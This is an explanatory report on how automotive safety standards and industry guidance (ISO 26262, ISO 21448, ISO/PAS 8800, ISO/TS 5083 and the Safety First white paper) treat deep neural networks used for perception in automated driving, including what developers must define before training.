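# Safety assurance for deep neural networks in automated driving: offline training, supervision and safety artifacts

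## Why does a trained network need safety measures of its own?

Safety assurance for deep neural networks in automated driving means showing, with measurements and documents, that a vehicle can rely on software whose behaviour came from training data and not from a programmer's instructions. Most of that software turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the pedestrians, vehicles, lanes and signs around the car, a task called perception. Vehicle makers already had standards and long practice for conventional software, but much of that practice assumes that somebody wrote down what the software should do and that somebody else can read how it does it, and neither assumption holds very well for a trained network.

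### The driving system and the detector inside it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. At level 2 the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road, but a person must still take over on request. At level 4 no one has to take over, because if the car cannot finish the trip, the system itself brings it to a state of lower risk, such as a standstill. The focus here is on levels 3 and 4, because at those levels no driver is watching for the perception software's mistakes.

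Both levels apply only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Lanyi and Syguda, 2019), a presentation from the supplier Continental, gives the example of a level 3 traffic jam pilot. The pilot drives only on structurally separated roads, at up to 60 km/h, behind another vehicle, in daylight, without rain and above freezing. It does not change lanes or enter construction sites. Pedestrians and cyclists are outside this ODD, but the sensors must still detect them, presumably because a stranded motorist can step onto a motorway.

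Engineers divide automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that produces a 3D point cloud) supply the measurements. A deep neural network (DNN), a layered mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, turns these measurements into a list of objects. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and the steering and brakes carry out the plan. In 3D object detection, the running example below, each entry in the list has a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a box giving the object's position, size and heading. In a design of this kind, the planner works from the list rather than the image, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list and no other sensor fills the gap, the car will not brake for that pedestrian.

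Developers train the detector on labelled examples, which are images or lidar scans with the correct boxes already marked. For each batch of examples, a training program compares the network's boxes with the labelled ones, computes an error score called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the parameters. All of this happens offline, before release. They freeze the parameters because each test result applies only to the parameter values that were tested. If a car kept adjusting them on the road, it would soon be driving with an untested function.

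Those test results are used in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety artifact is any document, dataset, log, piece of code or report from development that serves as evidence in that argument. The slides in vbw's *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019) outline an industry proposal for developing a network in four steps, each of which should produce such artifacts.

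### Faults and insufficiencies

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) together cover the older safety problems. One of them, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour in the car's electronics, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Analysts grade each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how well a driver could control it. The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D (Borg, Englund and colleagues, *Safely Entering the Deep*, 2018). Level D brings the strictest requirements on development and testing, while a function that falls below A needs only normal quality management.

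ISO 26262 addresses departures from the intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. But a pedestrian detector can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware works and its code has no bugs. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, the developers never listed an uncommon road sign and the system cannot handle it. A sensor with too short a range is a performance insufficiency.

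*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) criticized this standard's 2019 forerunner for considering machine learning only up to automation level 2, where a driver is still there to catch mistakes. The 2022 edition covers levels 1 to 5, and its introduction identifies machine learning as an area where such insufficiencies are particularly relevant. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is current but under review.

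### One failure, link by link

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. The component then produces a wrong output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency and which may contribute to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the supplier Bosch, points out that nobody foresaw electric scooters, that many detection datasets lack them, and that a detector would therefore tend to class a scooter rider as a pedestrian. Suppose a car with such a detector is travelling at 50 km/h. The functional insufficiency is the network's inability to tell a scooter rider from a walker. The triggering condition is a rider six metres from the car's lane, heading towards it at 20 km/h. The wrong output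 is a correctly placed box labelled "pedestrian". If the planner assumes that pedestrians walk at 5 km/h, it expects the rider to reach the lane in a little over four seconds, but the rider will get there in about one. The car therefore holds its speed, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether this ends in injury depends on where the car is when the rider reaches the lane and on whether anyone can still react.

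If the planner uses the rider's measured speed instead of a speed assumed from the class, the car brakes even though the label is still wrong. Abrecht and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a detector mistakes an unfamiliar stop-type sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, and no hazard follows. Sämann and colleagues also distinguish an error of the network from a failure of the system, and infer that safety measures belong at both levels. ISO makes a related distinction between an insufficiency that leads directly to hazardous behaviour and one that does so only in combination with others, as when camera and lidar both miss the same person.

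A network can also detect an obstacle that isn't there. In an example from ISO, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily.

The same wrong output from a network can have unrelated causes, so Abrecht and colleagues argue against working backwards from the output to suppress it. A detector may miss a stop sign because someone has put an adversarial patch in the scene (a printed pattern designed to mislead the network), or because that type of sign never occurred in the training data. Training on adversarial patterns may help in the first case but does nothing in the second. They therefore catalogue the sources of functional insufficiencies, which they call safety concerns. They list fourteen, in four groups: the open world in which the car operates, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its analysis and evaluation.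 Only the data and network groups are specific to deep learning; the other two affect any component of an automated vehicle, though a network makes them worse.

### What ordinary software assurance takes for granted

Conventional assurance starts from a specification of what the software must do for every relevant kind of input, and every later step checks the software against it. The open-world group explains why nobody can write such a specification for a pedestrian detector. Engineers can easily describe an intersection for a planner by its lanes, signals and road users, but a camera-based detector also depends on lighting, weather, colour and texture. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The ODD can therefore guide data collection, but it cannot define the right answer for each image. Developers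 use networks precisely for tasks that they cannot specify in rules, so the lack of a full specification is not simply a defect.

The remaining concerns in this group are coverage and change over time. Any finite sample will miss some of what happens on the road, and a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a common, mild one. After sampling stops, sensors age, seasons and clothing fashions change, and new vehicles appear. Engineers call the resulting gap between the training data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift".

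There is no full specification, so the data has to serve as one. The data group covers the ways the data can be inadequate for this.

- Wrong labels damage the network in training and then, if the test data has the same errors, also distort the measurement of the damage.
- Biases enter because some people are rarer than others on the street, wheelchair users for instance, and because developers choose where to record. Adding examples of an under-represented group can also affect performance on the rest.
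- Domain mismatch arises when the recordings come from another camera or region, or from a simulator whose images differ from real ones.
- Leakage occurs when nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training and the test set, so that the test partly measures memory.

Code review also reveals little about how a trained network will behave. A reviewer can inspect the program that runs the network, but that program is mostly generic arithmetic, and the parameter values distinguish a good detector from a bad one. Borg and colleagues, who combined a literature review with workshops for automotive experts in Sweden, concluded that the source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing of ISO 26262 do not apply to networks. Branch coverage, for example, is the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that a test has executed. For ordinary code, a low figure warns of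 untested behaviour. A typical network runs much the same operations for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can bring the figure close to 100 per cent while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles pedestrians.

Abrecht and colleagues list this incomprehensibility among the network's characteristics, together with brittleness, unreliable estimates of uncertainty, and side effects of choices made in building the model. One such choice is the loss. Standard training minimises an average,

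(1/N) × [L(f(x_1), y_1) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N)],

where f is the network, x_i an input, y_i its label, L the loss and N the number of examples. Every example has the same weight. Safety engineers, by contrast, think of risk as exposure multiplied by severity. How often a situation occurs in the data can represent exposure, but nothing in the average represents severity unless developers put it there, for example with extra weights. A standard loss has no term for the fact that mistaking a person for road surface is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

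Testers of ordinary software avoid trying every input by dividing the inputs into classes, testing a few values from each, and inferring that the rest will behave alike. Brittleness undermines this inference for neural networks, because a change that leaves the meaning of a scene intact can greatly alter the output. In one experiment that Abrecht and colleagues cite, pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey led a network to detect a person. On the road, the same weakness can make a pedestrian's bounding box appear and disappear between consecutive video frames although hardly anything in the scene has moved, so a correct detection in one frame is weak evidence about the next.

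A confidence score looks like the obvious remedy, since the car could slow down whenever the score drops. The trouble lies in how the score arises. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each class and convert the raw scores with a formula called softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c)],

where c is the number of classes. The results are positive and sum to 1, so they look like probabilities. But the formula only compares the listed classes with one another. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, car and cyclist, and a mailbox produces raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "pedestrian" 0.99, although the right answer is not on the list. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that such values are not probabilities of being correct. Even for familiar objects the scores are often poorly calibrated, which means that boxes with a score of 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten, and calibration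 gets worse on data unlike the training data. Sämann and colleagues likewise warn of false predictions with high confidence. These are the dangerous ones, because a planner that relies on the score has no reason to slow down.

The evaluation group concerns what can still be measured when specification and code review fall short, which is usually average performance on a test set. Averages can hide differences that matter for safety. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a hundred have the same average miss rate, even if one misses only people 80 metres away and the other only people just ahead of the bumper. Abrecht and colleagues also describe networks that score equally well on their loss but have different, non-obvious weaknesses, because training only partly determines their behaviour. What developers intend, what they specify and what training produces can all differ. Rare cases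 are the hardest to judge because there are few examples for either training or testing.

### Five limitations, rated in 2026

The Bosch catalogue does not rank its fourteen concerns. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates the five limitations that Sämann and colleagues proposed in 2020. It assesses both the harm each limitation could cause by accident and how an attacker could exploit it, for a camera-based perception module at levels 3 and 4. To do this, it combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

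| Limitation | Hazard on the road | Possible attack | Security risk, as rated by Pavlitska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Missed objects in unfamiliar conditions | An object unlike the training data, placed in front of the car | High |
| Robustness | Misclassification after small or crafted changes to the input | A sticker that makes a vehicle register as empty road; manipulated training images | High |
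| Explainability | Failure modes that developers cannot find or trace | Misclassification that escapes notice | Medium |
| Plausibility | Impossible objects that set off wrong manoeuvres | Objects with unrealistic shapes | Medium |
| Efficiency | Detection too late to brake or steer | Flickering lights that slow perception | Medium; low for delayed outputs |

Limited generalisation and robustness stand out because much the same weakness can cause an accident or be exploited in an attack. Lack of explainability rarely causes a crash by itself, but it makes the other weaknesses harder to find. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs as having a relatively low safety impact and a higher security risk.

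The ratings are the three researchers' judgement, made without incident data or a wider panel of experts, so they are more useful for deciding what to examine first than for estimating how likely a problem is. Some would change with the system. For example, the safety rating for implausible outputs assumes a driver who may be able to regain control, but at level 4 there may be no driver. Pavlitska and colleagues also say training data is easy to poison, though a manufacturer that records and labels all its data in-house might disagree. Their hazard analysis comes from ISO 26262, whereas ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

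The assessment also uses the 2020 paper's distinction between weaknesses that a network acquires in development and weaknesses inherent in the technology. Weaknesses caused by poor labels or too little data are acquired, and developers can often correct them. Vulnerability to adversarial patterns may be at least partly inherent, in which case better training reduces it but does not eliminate it. The car then also needs safety measures outside the network, such as a second type of sensor or an observer (a separate software component that checks the network while the car drives).

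## How do the standards tell developers to treat a network?

The documents on this question all tell developers to treat a trained network as a single software component of the driving system, with defined inputs, outputs and requirements, and to add new kinds of work where ordinary software practice offers no method. Eleven companies proposed this in a white paper in July 2019. ISO published its own version in 2020, then issued a separate specification on artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles, and replaced the 2020 version in 2025. All of these documents build on ISO 26262.

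### Which ISO 26262 methods still work

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through Part 6 of ISO 26262, the software part, requirement by requirement, using the 2011 edition, which the 2018 edition has since replaced. Part 6 lists 83 methods in 16 categories, from coding guidelines to integration testing. The assumption is that developers who work with enough rigour will reduce the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. This approach does not depend on measuring the finished program's error rate. The ASIL determines how much rigour is enough. For example, running two different programs in parallel is recommended at ASIL C and highly recommended at ASIL D.

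Two obstacles stand in the way of applying these methods to a network: nobody can fully specify the task, and nobody can read the trained parameters. To measure the effect of each obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share of methods that would remain usable:

S(a) = [C(m_1) × R(m_1, a) + … + C(m_n) × R(m_n, a)] / [R(m_1, a) + … + R(m_n, a)],

where a is the integrity level and m_1 to m_n are the methods of one type. C is 1 if a method remains usable and 0 if it does not. R is the weight, 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. They then averaged the scores over the four levels.

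If the model is readable but there is no specification, about half the methods can't be used. Verification (checking a design or program against its specification) scores 0.50, and testing scores 0.52. If there is a specification but the model is unreadable, verification falls to 0.26, while testing stays at 0.97 because a tester can run a program without understanding how it works.

Each score assumes that only one of the obstacles is present, but a pedestrian detector normally has both. A method must then work despite both, so by the same scoring at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods, by weight, could still apply. These limits apply to a network with no specification at all. Salay and Czarnecki argue that developers can usually write a partial specification, a rule that every correct output must obey even though it does not settle what the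 output should be. For example, the rule "a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall" does not define a pedestrian, but it can expose some false detections.

They assessed 52 of the 83 methods individually. The remaining 31 concern software architecture, integration and the final checks on the embedded software.

| Methods in Part 6 | Number | Do they transfer to a trained network? |
|---|---|---|
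| Coding guidelines | 8 | None directly; three could help in choosing a more readable type of model |
| Error detection in the architecture | 6 | Three do; three only as far as a partial specification reaches |
| Error handling in the architecture | 4 | All four |
| Notations for describing a unit's design | 4 | All four are in use, though without standard forms |
| Design principles for source code | 10 | None |
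| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | All four, given a partial specification |
| Unit testing | 5 | Two directly, one with changes, one as far as a partial specification reaches, one not at all |
| Code coverage measures | 3 | None directly for a neural network, but researchers have proposed substitutes |
| Verification of the finished unit | 8 | Two need a readable model; the other six depend largely on methods still in research |

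The 18 coding guidelines and design principles are the methods that most clearly don't apply to a network. They restrict how a programmer writes code, for example by ruling out recursion and hidden data flow, but no programmer writes a network's parameters. Their purpose, to prevent faults and keep the program readable, still matters. Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted principles that serve it for machine learning, and they count this as a gap. The error-handling methods still apply because they operate outside the component. For example, a car can fall back on a reduced function whether the failed component was programmed or trained.

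Failed tests are a harder problem because a network normally gets some of its test examples wrong. Unit tests under Part 6 have to show that the software meets its specification, so each failure is serious and someone must assess it. That is reasonable for ordinary code, where programmers can remove every error they know of. Engineers accept a very low rate of random hardware failures because they cannot eliminate them, and in this respect a network resembles hardware more than software. Salay and Czarnecki would set a maximum error rate according to the safety requirements and their ASIL, and use the surrounding architecture to deal with the remaining errors.

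They also amended three of the standard's requirements and added twelve, most of which concern data, the choice of model, training and testing. The first addition requires developers to ask whether they need machine learning at all. If they can completely specify a safety requirement, they must program it. They can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because no one can list everything that makes an object a pedestrian, but they can program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" using suitable sensors and signal processing. If one component has both requirements, developers should consider splitting it, so that ordinary software detects obstacles and a network is used only to detect pedestrians.

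The gate could remove a good deal of risk where the cautious requirement is sufficient. A car that brakes for every obstacle can avoid pedestrians without recognising them. But predicting where they will walk requires recognising them, and most urban driving involves such prediction, so the gate will rarely eliminate the network.

### The network as one component

Salay and Czarnecki assumed that machine learning would implement individual components rather than whole subsystems. A year later, eleven companies (Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen) recommended this approach in their white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*. In Appendix B, on deep neural networks, they cite Salay and Czarnecki and note that existing safety standards do not explicitly consider matters such as collecting datasets, choosing performance measures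 and handling uncertainty. They recommend a modular architecture, as in ISO 26262, with machine learning used as a software component, because they say it is clearer for developers and assessors.

Their example of such a component is a 3D object detector. Suppose the analysis of the whole vehicle produces the goal that the car must not hit pedestrians. Engineers divide this goal into requirements for each component: a stopping distance for the brakes, a reaction time for the planner, and, for the detector, a range within which it must report pedestrians, a permitted miss rate and a time limit per image. The detector's requirements become a set of key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measured quantities with required values.

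The planner's developers can work from the detector's stated outputs and error rates without knowing its layers. An assessor can compare the measured KPIs with the required ones. When the detector's developers retrain it, they repeat its tests and check whether the new version still meets the planner's assumptions. Without such a boundary, any change to the network would be a change to the entire driving function.

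Much depends on how well the engineers divide the goal. Salay and Czarnecki point out that if only the position of a box matters for safety, developers need not apply the same rigour to its class. This saves work if the planner brakes for anything in its path, but it would be a mistake with the planner in the scooter example, which assumed a walking speed because the box was labelled "pedestrian". A requirement on the detector is therefore right only for a particular planner, and a new planner can make it wrong even if the detector stays the same.

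The component also includes software around the network. The white paper distinguishes the design of this software from the design of the network itself, such as the type and order of its layers. The software prepares the sensor data, converts the network's output into the form the next component needs, and may include observers that check the network while it runs. The companies want this software to handle or mitigate unexpected behaviour by the network.

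Around the component they place four development steps:

- **Define** settles what the network has to do and which KPIs will measure it.
- **Specify** covers the data and the architecture.
- **Develop and Evaluate** covers training, testing and fitting the network to the car's computer.
- **Deploy and Monitor** covers its use on the road.

This process takes requirements from the system and software levels and returns measured KPIs and monitoring results to them. The companies list 22 example safety artifacts in addition to the documents that conventional development already produces: four from Define, nine from Specify, six from Develop and Evaluate, and three from Deploy and Monitor. More than half come from the first two steps, which fits a technology in which the data has to define much of what a specification normally would.

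Appendix B covers only supervised learning, which the companies describe as the most common kind in automated driving. It leaves out end-to-end networks. These turn raw sensor data directly into control commands, so they have no internal boundary where developers could state requirements for a detector.

Appendix B opens with a disclaimer that it "does not provide a complete solution" and that research may lead to revisions. The companies meant the white paper as a whole to contribute to standards work, not to be a standard or a minimum or maximum guideline. ISO took it up within about a year and a half.

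### From the white paper to ISO

In December 2020 the proposal reappeared in ISO's technical report ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*. Like the white paper, the report covers level 3 and level 4 systems. Its Annex B, "Using deep neural networks to implement safety-related elements for automated driving systems", has the same title as the white paper's Appendix B and takes up 12 of the report's 111 pages. In the main text, ISO lists validating systems based on machine learning as one of five key challenges.

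ISO sells the report, and the free preview ends before the annex. The shared title shows that the annex came from the white paper, but not how closely it follows the paper's wording. The white paper is free, so it remains the public source for the technical content of the four steps.

ISO published the replacement, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, on 28 April 2025 and completed the withdrawal of ISO/TR 4804 on 3 May. The new document is a technical specification, and its main clauses contain objectives and requirements, which ISO lists among the chief changes from the old report. ISO also revised the scope, the safety strategy and the annexes. Annex B is now titled "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI) – Application to automated driving systems" and is 17 pages long.

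The new title reflects the annex's changed role. In 2020 the annex was ISO's main guidance on networks in automated vehicles. By 2025 ISO had published a separate document on AI, and ISO describes the new annex as an application of that document to automated driving. The new annex's title and the free preview don't show whether it still includes the four steps under their old names.

One clause of the ISO specification exempts every automated driving system, and every related element, that was in operation or under development before its publication. The specification would therefore not apply to a level 4 system that a manufacturer began developing in 2024 and released in 2027.

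### A specification for AI in all road vehicles

The separate document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, whether or not the vehicle drives itself. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, but ISO 21448 does not. The specification also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism for something else.

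ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older standards. It adapts or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, and it extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. An August 2024 draft listed Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 as the parts it adapted, but the final text refers only to the series. The specification also has an annex with ISO's own analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the draft, this annex covered Parts 4 and 6 of the 2018 edition, which is newer than the text Salay and Czarnecki assessed.

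Developers first have to divide the function into parts to decide which standard applies to each. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains ISO's terms for these parts. An AI system is an element of the vehicle that contains one or more AI components. An AI component is either a model or a step that processes data before or after the model, so it can be ordinary code. A model, such as a trained network with its parameters, draws inferences from an input.

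Applied to a car that detects pedestrians and brakes for them, the division looks like this:

| Part of the function | Term | Standard that governs it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole function, from camera to brakes | Item | ISO 26262 |
| The brake controller | Element outside the AI system | ISO 26262 |
| The detector with its surrounding code | AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Code that resizes the camera image | AI component, but not a model | ISO 26262 |
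| The trained network | AI component and model | ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO 21448 also covers functional insufficiencies of the camera and the perception function, so all three standards apply to a pedestrian detector. The division refines the white paper's distinction between the network and the software around it. Programmers can still follow ISO 26262 for the resizing code, and only the network and the AI system as a whole need the new process.

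Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied the division to a simpler case without cameras or lidar. In it, a network estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low could lead to overcharging and, at worst, a fire. A conventional monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. The developers can assign the strictest requirements to the monitor, which is simple enough to meet them, but only if it can detect every way the network might fail. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements stay with the network. Shifting requirements to a monitor is harder for a network that detects pedestrians, because no similarly simple measurement shows that it has missed one.

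### When the ASIL is too low to raise an alarm

A network can also receive too little scrutiny because its function falls below ASIL A and so needs only quality management (QM). In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm (2026) warn against assuming that a network in such a function is harmless. They examined a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, a network mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car offers the feature, and the driver accepts.

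They rated the severity of the possible collision at 2 out of 3, the exposure at 2 out of 4 and the driver's difficulty in controlling the car at 2 out of 3. This combination gives QM under ISO 26262, where the analysis would normally stop. By their account, ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk when the severity and controllability ratings are above zero, however rarely the situation occurs. If the assessed risk is too high, developers need further safety measures, and for the network they should follow ISO/PAS 8800.

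The example is hypothetical and assumes that the remaining risk would be too high, so it shows a gap in the procedure but not how often the gap matters. The gap should matter less at automation levels 3 and 4 because, with no driver watching the road, the same situation would probably get the worst controllability rating, 3, which would give ASIL A. Even so, a manufacturer that screens its networks by ASIL alone could miss some that need attention.

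### The lifecycle in outline

The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 runs from requirements to monitoring, like the white paper's four steps. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as iterative and based on the V-model, which is standard in automotive engineering and pairs each design stage with a stage of checks. Developers begin by starting the assurance argument. They then derive the AI safety requirements, prepare the data, develop the model, verify and validate the AI system, and monitor it in operation. If they modify the system after release, they must approve it again before it returns to the road.

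The clauses in ISO's contents list can be matched to the four steps. Clause 9, on deriving safety requirements, roughly corresponds to Define. Clauses 10 and 11, on architecture and data, correspond to Specify, and clause 12, on verification and validation, to much of Develop and Evaluate. Clause 14, on measures during operation, corresponds to Deploy and Monitor. Separate clauses cover the assurance argument, safety analysis and confidence in the software tools used for training. Each of the nine clauses from safety management to tools ends with a list of work products, the counterpart of the white paper's safety artifacts.

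This list deliberately omits hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. They carry it out under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083. In this scheme, a network has no hazards of its own. Its developers receive safety requirements that others have derived from the vehicle's hazards, and they have to show that the network meets them.

Developers sometimes cannot show that a network meets its requirement. Skoglund and colleagues give three possible reasons: suitable data is hard to find, the network does not generalise to new conditions, or the evidence of compliance with the standard is too weak. The lifecycle therefore lets engineers return to the vehicle level, where they can restrict the operational design domain (the conditions in which the car drives itself), add a different kind of sensor or algorithm, or build in redundancy. They then give the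 network a requirement it can meet. If a pedestrian detector performs poorly at night, for example, they might restrict automated driving to daylight.

This feedback is the main practical difference from ordinary component development, where a supplier who misses a requirement is normally expected to fix the component. It can also make the vehicle less safe if developers relax a requirement that the network cannot meet and no other part compensates. An assessor would want to see the relaxed requirement and the compensating change recorded together.

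ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project and does not prescribe how good a network has to be. For example, it sets no permitted miss rate for a pedestrian detector. Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document also leaves out the details of particular methods, and ISO gives deep neural networks as an example of such a method.

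ISO could hardly have set such a figure, since the right value depends on the ODD, the other sensors and the planner. Without one, two manufacturers can both follow the specification and hold their detectors to very different limits, and an assessor has to judge each set of limits on its merits. The white paper lists kinds of KPI but gives no required values either.

### What force the documents have

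These documents, published by ISO or a group of companies, are voluntary, but they become binding if a customer writes them into a contract or a regulator refers to them. Vehicle law comes from governments, for example through China's mandatory national standards, and from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations many countries apply.

Voluntary documents differ in what they require of a company that claims conformity. ISO separates normative text, which the company must follow, from informative text, which only explains or advises. The annexes on networks in ISO/TR 4804 and ISO/TS 5083 are informative, so a company can conform to ISO/TS 5083 without following its Annex B. By contrast, the main clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 are about AI and contain requirements.

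| Document | Date | Kind of document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety First white paper, Appendix B | July 2019 | Industry publication, not a standard | Free to read |
| ISO/TR 4804, Annex B | December 2020 | Informative annex to a technical report | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary specification | Current, marked for revision |
| ISO/TS 5083, Annex B | April 2025 | Informative annex to a voluntary specification | Current, marked for revision |

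ISO has marked both current documents for revision: ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025, less than eight months after publishing it, and ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 February 2026. Marking a document for revision does not withdraw it, so developers can keep using both until ISO replaces them.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a planned ISO 8800 series, the successor to ISO/PAS 8800, as new projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary and basic concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set out the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle for all types of AI. ISO intends later parts to refine these requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. Parts 1 and 2 are to be full International Standards, which have a higher status than a publicly available specification such as ISO/PAS 8800. Registration is the start of the work,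 so neither part yet has a text that developers could apply.

Two planned technical reports could help with the questions that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open. The ISO working group on safety and AI in vehicles began both on 2 June 2026. ISO/TR 25016 is intended to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. ISO/TR 25026 has the working title *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Technical reports do not set requirements, so even a report on metrics would not oblige a manufacturer to reach a particular miss rate. For now, each manufacturer has to choose and defend its own limits, a task that begins before the network is trained.

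## What has to be defined before training begins?

Developers choose those limits in Define, the first of the white paper's four steps. Besides the usual inputs, outputs and requirements, the eleven companies want developers to specify the ODD, data attributes, the probabilistic form of the output, KPIs and hardware limits. They also offer eight guiding questions for 3D object detection, which fit under the same headings.

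| Heading | What to define | Guiding questions |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Weather, region, background, movement in the scene | What is the ODD? Must the network detect objects in the car's own lane, the next lane, on the shoulder? |
| Dataset attributes | Features of each class, list of classes, label quality, coverage | How many types of object? What size, shape and colour define each? How much data is there, and how can developers collect it? |
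| Probabilistic output | Confidence and its quality, behaviour over time, reproducibility | None |
| KPIs | Robustness, performance for each class | What detection rate? |
| Hardware | Memory, latency, optimisation, sensor calibration | Which processor, and what limits does it impose? |

The empty cell matters because developers have to decide in advance what the planner should do when a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of, say, 0.8, and how far that score may change between consecutive images. None of the eight questions covers these decisions or how many false alarms are tolerable. The companies do say that their list is incomplete.

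The car's hardware has to be defined before training because it limits how fast the network can run and how large it can be. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in every tenth of a second the network takes to produce a result. A network that performs well on a large computer may also have to be shrunk to fit the car's memory, which can change what it detects.

The companies name six kinds of KPI: performance on test data with respect to the safety goals, robustness to disturbances and attacks, understandability, the sanity of the component's output, latency, and generalisation to unseen data within the ODD. Latency has an obvious unit, but they give none for understandability. They also want KPIs to be "measurable and reachable". "Reachable" is an awkward requirement because a safety case needs a miss rate that follows from the risk to people, not one chosen because a network can reach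 it. Lanyi and Syguda call the companies' shared material a minimum basis and add that each product needs further measures specific to its ODD.

### What a usable entry looks like

Define produces four artifacts. The entries below are invented, for a level 4 car that drives in a city at up to 50 km/h.

| Artifact | What it fixes | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset specification | Attributes the data must have | Pedestrians 20 to 40 m away, at night, in rain, partly hidden: at least 2,000 people from at least 500 separate drives |
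| Labelling specification | Classes, their boundaries, rules for labellers | A person riding an electric scooter is a "scooter rider", and the box encloses both. A person pushing one is a "pedestrian" |
| DNN requirements specification | ODD, function and safety requirements | Report every pedestrian up to 40 m ahead, in the car's lane or within 10 m of it, within 100 ms |
| KPI specification | Measured quantities and their limits | Missed pedestrian encounters: at most 5 in 100,000, separately for day, night and rain, at one fixed confidence threshold |

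Each entry in the operational design domain (ODD) should contain something a second person can check and record the assumption behind it. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a network that stops a factory robot arm when a person comes near. Its ODD entry for human movement gives a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, along with limits for arm and leg speed and for acceleration. The entry also records the assumption that these limits apply only to personnel covered by the safety function.

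The factory entry for a person's speed would be too low on the road. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) assumes 2.8 metres per second, a fast walk, erring towards overestimation. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² takes about 3.3 seconds and 26 metres to stop. In that time a person covers 5 metres at the factory speed and 9 at the road speed, so a detector specified with the factory speed would cover too narrow a strip beside the lane.

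Class boundaries need to be defined just as carefully. The companies give the example of a person on a Segway, who could be labelled a "person" or a "cyclist". If labellers decide this case by case, the network will be trained on inconsistent labels.

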